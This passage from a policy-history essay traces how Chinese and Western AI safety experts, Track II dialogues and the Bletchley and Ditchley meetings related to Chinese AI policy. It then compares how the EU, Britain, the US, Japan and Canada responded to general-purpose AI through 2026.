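This group had already addressed very advanced AI in Chinese policy documents, though not prominently. Zeng was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of AI released in May 2019. Most of the document covers matters such as privacy, fairness and jobs, but its last item encourages research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Three weeks later Xue's committee issued principles that end with a call to anticipate "potential future risks from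 increasingly advanced AI". In 2021 the committee issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

### Foreign contacts before the summit

The best-documented channel to the United States was a Track II dialogue, a series of regular talks between unofficial experts, often with their governments' knowledge. Fu's centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held the first meeting in Beijing in October 2019. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who then led Brookings, described the first three meetings in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020).

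The talks were about military AI. The two teams discussed which targets AI weapons should never attack, how much human oversight the weapons need, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data. They agreed that the weapons should obey the laws of war and remain under appropriate human control. The Chinese side also proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy. The talks prepared the participants to discuss accidents and escalation, but not general-purpose models that private companies might release to the public.

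The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for this long-running dialogue between American and Chinese AI experts, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The dialogue therefore did not depend on Open Philanthropy, but it did overlap with the American national-security network. Fu recalls joining Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt for a discussion of AI in Beijing in November 2019, when Schmidt was chairing the US commission that treated AI largely as a contest with China.

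Contacts with Britain were more closely connected to work on frontier risk. In 2020 Zeng co-wrote a paper on cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone, both then at Cambridge. Whittlestone was later a lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*. GovAI had published research on China's AI strategy in 2018.

The new interest in AI after ChatGPT made these contacts much more visible. Zeng signed the one-sentence extinction statement in May 2023. In June, five months before the Bletchley summit, the government-backed Beijing Academy of AI held a forum on safety and alignment at its annual conference, with help from Concordia AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke at the forum by video, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell of Berkeley also addressed the conference. All three were among the best-known Western voices on AI risk.

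In July the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reported that China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, and Zeng both spoke. Zeng, who spoke as an expert, warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He was a government adviser, but his speech was not an official statement of China's position.

### Autumn 2023 in order

| Date | What governments and the UN did | What scientists did |
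|---|---|---|
| 18 October | Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing | Chinese and Western scientists began a three-day meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford |
| Late October | The UN secretary-general named an advisory body on AI, with Zeng as a member | Twenty-four experts, four of them Chinese, published a paper on AI risks |
| 31 October | | The Ditchley group published its statement |
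| 1 November | Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui spoke at Bletchley, and China joined the declaration | Representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI attended |
| 2 November | Ten countries and the EU discussed testing with AI companies, without China | |
| 15 November | Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI | |

Yao and Russell convened the Ditchley meeting with Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, organised it with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

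The statement appears in English and Chinese in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), with 19 signatories. Four of them worked in China: Yao, Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang. Zhang Hongjiang's exact role that month is uncertain, because CHAI lists him as chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, while Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, calls him an adviser to the academy. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. If an AI system crossed an agreed "red line", its developer would have to shut down every copy immediately. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budget on safety.

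The English text warns that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese text has "will pose". The stronger wording may be loose translation, but the Chinese signatories had clearly not softened the warning for readers in China.

The Western participants came largely from the older safety network. Elizabeth Seger and Fynn Heide were research scholars at GovAI, and Gillian Hadfield had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had made similar proposals. Max Tegmark led the Future of Life Institute, which had published the March pause letter and, like CHAI, had advised the US commission on AI. Heide also co-wrote a guide for organisers of such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which draws on research into Track II diplomacy and was published on the same day as the Ditchley statement.

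Four Chinese experts also co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, the late October paper. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, they were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist on Xue's committee. The paper makes a similar call to spend a third of research budgets on safety and warns of an irreversible loss of human control. So three of the seven people the science ministry appointed in 2019 put their names to one of the two texts that autumn.

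Wu, the official at Bletchley, was a vice minister in the same ministry. He asked for stronger management of technological risks, human control of AI, and a greater voice for developing countries. Tse of Concordia AI also attended and gave other participants his organisation's new report on AI safety in China.

### What the official texts share with the scientists' statements

The dates make it very unlikely that the Ditchley meeting brought China to Bletchley. Xi announced his initiative on the day the meeting opened, and the participants published nothing until the day before the summit. Officials must have settled the initiative's text before the meeting, and almost certainly China's attendance at Bletchley too. If the scientists influenced those decisions, they did so earlier, through their committees and private advice.

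The best textual evidence for such influence is the phrase about human control, which appeared in the 2021 norms from Xue's committee. Two years later, the Global AI Governance Initiative told developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and Wu made the same point at Bletchley. But the 2021 norms came from a committee of Wu's own ministry, so he did not need a scientist to suggest the idea in 2023. The idea is also general enough for almost any government to accept.

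The agreement between officials and scientists becomes much weaker in the details:

| Subject | Ditchley statement | Global AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A serious risk from future systems | AI should always remain under human control |
| Extinction | A possible result within decades | Not mentioned |
| Terrorism | AI may soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction | Countries should work together against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised crime |
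| Duties on developers | Registration, independent audits, shutdown at red lines | Testing and assessment according to risk level |
| Rights of states | Not a main subject | Respect for sovereignty; equal rights to develop and use AI |
| International body | A coordination process for advanced AI | Discussion of an institution within the UN framework |

Chinese regulators had started to make binding AI rules before most Western governments, but for different reasons. They regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, mostly to control what people could see and share. A draft security standard from October 2023 listed 31 risks for companies to test, including violations of "socialist core values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. It did not address dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. In the same month, ten government departments finished rules on ethics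 reviews. These require outside experts to review some highly autonomous systems before developers build them, which is closer to what the scientists wanted.

The Track II talks offer a better match, although it concerns nuclear weapons. By April 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use them. Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons that November. The United States had already adopted this principle in its 2022 nuclear policy, so the American team did not have to persuade its government. The dialogue may have helped persuade the Chinese government, but the order of the two statements, seven months apart, is weak evidence by itself.

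### Reasons of state

Sunak had to invite China before any expert could help it take part, and he did so despite strong objections. Xi gave up little by accepting. Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that the Bletchley delegates did not try to agree on enforceable rules. By joining, China appeared as one of the main AI powers and had a say in the declaration.

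China took part in the general discussion, but its invitation did not extend to the second-day session on how governments and AI companies should test models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments that attended that session, and China is not among them.

Xi's initiative shows these interests more clearly than the Bletchley declaration does. He announced it to developing countries that China wanted as partners, and it promises every country an equal right to develop AI. It also opposes the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain, plainly a reply to the American chip controls. Washington had tightened those controls only one day earlier, so Chinese officials were probably responding to the original rules of October 2022. None of this came from the safety researchers, and some of the American experts in the previous sections had helped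 create the chip controls.

A government that wants a place in international talks can also fear losing control of AI, and a Chinese scientist who believes in the risk has good reason to present safety as a way to gain that place. Analysts mostly disagree about how much weight to give each motive. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw a significant shift over two years in how people in Chinese AI discussed safety. Singer and colleagues argue that the Bletchley summit and the extinction statement helped legitimise safety as a policy priority in China, though one ranked below economic growth.

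Concordia AI was more hopeful at the time. It took China's signature as a sign of "appetite in China to engage globally", and predicted that the reputation of Ditchley's Chinese conveners would make their proposals more appealing in China. Concordia AI attended the summit and works to promote such cooperation, so it was not neutral. The spending target is a fair test of its prediction. Sixth Tone later reported, citing Concordia AI, that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang was still complaining that worldwide spending on controlling AI was far too low, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

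### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The British and American safety institutes gave the Chinese experts something specific to ask for, a Chinese equivalent. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea when Tegmark raised it at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly argued for an institute in July, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. The Communist Party's leaders promised a system for supervising AI safety the same month. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become China's institute.

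The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Xue introduced at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported. Yao gave a speech, and Fu announced the association to English-speaking readers in a newspaper article. Tsinghua provides the association's address and telephone number. The association's members include the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the institute where Zeng works.

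A document that the association presented in Paris is some of the best evidence of how the two sets of ideas merged. It calls for scientific agreement on "red lines" and for warning thresholds for systems that may pose "existential risks", both of which recall Ditchley. It also calls for cooperation against the use of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime, the three groups named in Xi's initiative. The scientists had kept their own main concern and added the government's language. Because many of the same people were involved in both projects, the document is better evidence that they had gained a semi-official platform than that they had persuaded officials.

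It is unclear how much power the platform gives them. Fu said the association had government support, but DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* found no clear sign that it was a government office. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* dismissed it as a loose network without a secretariat and suggested Beijing had not yet decided on its approach. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget. They concluded that the government had probably backed it mainly to take part in international talks, although they called it a "significant victory" for the experts. They noted that its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

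China has taken some steps at home since then. In April 2025 the Politburo, in a meeting led by Xi, warned of "unprecedented risks" from AI and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought that the association's leaders might be influencing Xi's circle. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, had signed Chinese safety commitments modelled partly on international ones, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in July 2025. In September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* described Chinese policymakers as mostly seeing AI as powerful but governable, a far less alarmed view than that of Yao, who warned in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing.

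People outside the expert networks have also mostly run the official talks between China and the United States. Diplomats held the first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that September that officials had held the next one as part of trade negotiations. At their summit later that month, the two presidents agreed on a further dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out that neither side agreed to slow anything down, and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

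Fu's centre may have contributed to the incident channel. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, its deputy director, Xiao Qian, urged both countries to strengthen communication about major AI incidents. Xiao's essay appears in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, which counts 14 rounds of talks with Brookings since 2019. But hotlines are an old idea in arms control, so officials could have thought of one themselves. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", so even the dialogue's American host does not claim that the experts could have kept it going against their governments' wishes.

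### Influence without fellowships

The Chinese network had no equivalent of Horizon or TechCongress, whose fellowships can place young specialists in senators' offices in Washington. By 2023 it hardly needed one to reach senior officials, because its leading members were deans, a former vice minister and the heads of state-backed institutes. Xue already chaired the committee that advised the ministry. Foreigners also use Tsinghua to gain access to Chinese leaders. In October 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang discussed AI governance with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, which Tim Cook of Apple chairs, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

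Training programmes still mattered on the Western side. Heide, a GovAI research scholar, was the press contact for Ditchley and later co-founded the organisation that runs the dialogues. The Chinese side brought eminent people who had access to ministers, and junior researchers supported by Western donors did much of the organising.

Experts who can reach ministers may still lack the staff to carry out a policy. Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff by 2025, while the Chinese association left any testing to its members. The reason was probably political choice more than a shortage of talent, because several members already test models for dangerous abilities. The government could have given one of them authority over Chinese developers but had not done so when the association was launched.

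Chinese experts also have less room to oppose their government than think tanks in Washington or London. The state supervises the institutes they run, and the presidents of their universities are usually party officials. Fu's article on the new association shows how this can affect an argument about safety. Bengio had warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe, and Fu replied that open models make problems easier to find. This is a respectable position that many Western researchers share, but it also suits China's leading AI companies.

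## Would the response have come without these people?

ChatGPT reached Washington and London when the specialists were already there, so nobody can work out from the history of either capital alone what officials would have done without them. Other governments faced the same chatbot in the same month with far fewer specialists. The United States also went through a second round of alarm in 2026, after President Trump's administration had dismissed many of the people hired under Biden. Neither comparison is a clean experiment, but the four views lead to different expectations:

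- If people already in office made a fast response possible, governments with more of them should have acted sooner, and the United States should have slowed down once they left.
- If one donor's network steered the agenda, concern about catastrophe should be strongest where its money went, mainly the United States and Britain.
- If leaders, companies and new recruits did the work, governments should have acted at about the same time whatever their networks, and a new alarm should produce new measures even without the old staff.
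- If civil-rights researchers were pushed aside, protections against existing harms should have lost ground wherever the frontier agenda gained it.

### Five governments after ChatGPT

The last column of the table is rough, because there is no common count of AI-policy specialists by country.

| Government | First step on frontier or general-purpose models | What followed | Specialists before ChatGPT |
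|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Drafts from late 2021; governments' common position on 6 December 2022 | Binding law, agreed in December 2023 | A three-person lobbying office, plus digital-rights groups |
| Britain | April 2023: taskforce | Summit and testing institute, no law | FHI, GovAI, CSER and CLTR |
| United States | May 2023: White House meeting with companies | Voluntary commitments, reporting duties, testing institute | CSET, CNAS, RAND, 15 fellows and several White House officials |
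| Japan | May 2023: G7 talks called the Hiroshima Process | Voluntary international code; testing institute in February 2024 | No well-known group devoted to frontier risk |
| Canada | September 2023: voluntary code for generative AI | C$50 million for an institute, announced in April 2024 | Leading AI scientists and a few policy researchers |

The four national governments all acted within ten months of ChatGPT's release, and Japan moved about as fast as the United States, so the number of specialists explains little of the timing. Japan had its own reason to hurry because it chaired the G7 that year.

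Canada had some of the world's most eminent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto team set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. It was still the slowest of the four. Bengio's best-known official work in 2023 was for Britain. The Canadian case gives some support to the view that policy training and government contacts matter more than scientific talent.

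Networks seem to matter more for the kind of measure a government chose. Araujo and colleagues write that the British process leading to Bletchley heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes. Japan could copy an institute without having researchers who would have thought of one. Japan's speed therefore doesn't prove that specialists were unnecessary, because it may be enough for one government to have them.

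Even in Britain, some of the response had other origins. In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. It also thought that many hopes and fears about AI, including those about superintelligence, were "out of kilter with reality". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts this history for GovAI, which had no obvious interest in crediting the Lords. It also recounts that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, warned the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators", and that no policy immediately followed. A leader's interest was evidently not enough without a product that voters could try.

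### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

In late 2021 Slovenia was chairing the Council, where EU governments negotiate, and proposed that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". The European Commission's draft regulated AI by its use, so the proposal would have left most developers of those systems outside the law. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* thought the exclusion might cover every commercially relevant system.

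The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a group worried about catastrophe, opened a Brussels office with three staff in mid-2021. Its best-known backers were Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, so it did not depend on Open Philanthropy. On 21 March 2022 FLI's president, Max Tegmark, asked a European Parliament hearing to hold general-purpose systems to the draft's Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022).

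Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) offered legislators draft articles. Developers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database and pass an outside assessment before sale. FLI argued that a flaw in a general model, such as anti-Muslim bias, spreads to every product built on it. Citing ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, it also argued that a large developer can check a model better than hundreds of small European firms can. Its case for these duties had little to do with extinction.

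France had taken over the chair by then, and in May it proposed that builders of general-purpose systems meet standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and manage their risks. Jones (2022) announced in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, "France backs major FLI position". The match is close, but it is weaker evidence of FLI's influence than it looks, because Article 15 was the Commission's own text and any lawyer who wanted to cover these systems would have started there. The French draft also included Google's suggestion of a duty to share information with companies further down the supply chain. The law professor Lilian Edwards, who had just run a workshop with FLI for parliamentary assistants, told New Statesman that the draft was "a big improvement" on Slovenia's but not perfect.

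Observers disagreed about who had won. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico report, said Google and Microsoft had lost the argument to FLI, and quoted a parliamentary adviser, Kai Zenner, who called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic". Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, wrote in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that the companies had got the postponement they wanted. Each account is probably partly right. The governments' common position, adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, covered general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide later how the duties would apply.

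ChatGPT's popularity took legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In March 2023 the two members of the European Parliament leading on the AI Act proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Lobbying peaked that month, with 67 registered meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 meetings on AI between members and lobbyists by mid-October, two-thirds of them with industry and about a tenth with civil society. These figures measure access and cover only the meetings that members registered.

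Civil-rights researchers also pressed for the law to cover the original developers. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* announced a brief against exempting them, with 57 further signatories. The brief's lead authors included Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who had both advised the FTC, and Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of large language models. Such researchers complained in Washington that people worried about catastrophe had crowded them out, but in Brussels both groups wanted developers covered, and a bill already under consideration could address both sets of concerns.

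Parliament's June 2023 text created a category of "foundation models", whose developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate content would also have to make clear that the content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. Sarah Chander of the network European Digital Rights found the text much narrower than the earlier work on general-purpose systems.

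In the autumn the French government, which had earlier proposed duties on developers, called them too strict and joined Germany, Italy and Spain in challenging Parliament's approach. Mistral, a French start-up founded that May, hoped to build a European rival to ChatGPT, and a former French digital minister was advising it. Negotiators settled on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The French reversal is some of the best evidence in any of the five cases that company interests shaped policy, because it came once France had a developer of its own to protect.

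The EU began regulating general-purpose models before ChatGPT, with only a handful of frontier-risk specialists in Brussels. It could do so because it already had a bill with an obvious gap. The EU's drafts from 2022 and early 2023 resembled product-safety and human-rights law more than the American and British work on weapons and loss of control. That difference fits the claim that the networks in Washington and London, including the one Open Philanthropy funded, affected the content of American and British policy.

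### What lasted after governments changed

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and most of the staff hired under it had left within three months. When Labour took power in Britain in July 2024, it kept the institute and many of its leading people.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Reporting duties revoked; voluntary testing continued | Voluntary testing continued; Labour's promised law had not appeared by mid-2025 |
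| Institution | Renamed twice, with about $10 million a year | Renamed once, with £66 million a year |
| People | Most recruits gone; no permanent director in November 2026 | Ian Hogarth, Jade Leung and Yoshua Bengio all still involved in mid-2026 |
| Wording | "Safety" dropped from the name in June 2025 | "Safety" became "Security" in February 2025 |

In both countries, the measures that survived were ones the companies had accepted voluntarily. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the American centre still had agreements to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, a process that began under Biden. But the centre's official purpose had changed considerably. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government, and by March 2026 the spread of AI through the American economy came first in its list of focus areas (NIST, 2026).

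Old ties had become a liability by April 2026, when the centre's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump administration taps Chris Fall to lead CAISI*. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had managed federal science programmes, so the choice did not depend on the AI safety network. Fall resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

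What happened next suggests that the specialists of 2023 were not indispensable. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels in the spring of 2026, and on 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. The order also gave the National Security Agency classified tests to run, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Trump had put off a broader version due in May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

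PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says the new procedure closely mirrors Biden's mandatory one. The comparison is loose, because Biden's order required companies to submit reports, not to undergo a government review. The voluntary testing agreements, which never stopped, are a closer precedent.

In September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Four of the six companies represented had also signed the July 2023 commitments. The new terms are closer to the rules for company accounts than to anything in the frontier-safety papers, although *Frontier AI Regulation*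 had also asked for outside audits. A week later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former financial regulator, in charge of AI at the White House and gave a task force 120 days to report on risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

These events support the view that alarm, a president and the companies can produce a response with few of the earlier officials. They are a weaker guide to 2023, because by 2026 companies had been testing their models for years and anyone could look up how to write a testing agreement. The response also suffered from the lack of staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that the administration had not said how it would monitor the September accord.

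The EU kept its law but delayed part of it. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In June 2026 governments delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The older part of the law, which deals most directly with discrimination, will therefore take effect last. The civil-rights researchers feared this pattern, but the governments presented the delay as simplification, and nothing links it to people worried about catastrophe.

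### When an institute starts to supply people

Britain started with one frontier AI researcher in its technology department. By mid-2026 its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, far more than GovAI's small fellowships could have supplied. The institute had also set aside more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

In August 2025 Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, chose Jade Leung to replace Matt Clifford as his AI adviser. Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and would divide her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Two years earlier, Sunak had relied on an investor from outside government for such work, but by 2025 the state already employed a suitable candidate.

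But Leung had come from GovAI and OpenAI, so her appointment is also evidence of how far the Oxford network reached. The institute's chief scientist and research director had also made their names at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. An institute becomes a source of experts itself when someone who learned the subject there goes on to a senior post. None of this institute's leaders in 2026 clearly fits that description, though three years is a short time to produce one.

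### Limits of the comparison

Five governments are too few to separate the effect of expert networks from the effects of wealth, home-grown AI companies or the timing of elections. The two changes of government also differed, because Labour had promised to go further on AI safety than the Conservatives, while Trump had promised to undo Biden's policy. Many of Biden's recruits also held temporary posts that were easy to end.

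The five governments also influenced one another. The G7's code borrowed from the White House commitments. In August 2023 the American government sent the EU suggested edits to the draft AI Act, including one that would require outside experts checking foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent. The final Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. A later revision of *Regulatory Markets* (2023) quotes the Act's definition of those capabilities as ones that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The Bletchley declaration had used the same phrase for the same purpose five weeks before negotiators finished the Act. Some of the EU's apparently independent choices may therefore have come from London, where the older network was strongest.

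Donors and specialists went where governments were already paying attention to AI. FLI opened its Brussels office when the EU began to debate its AI law, and CSET opened in Washington shortly after Congress created a commission on AI. Those governments might therefore have acted early even if the specialists had stayed away.
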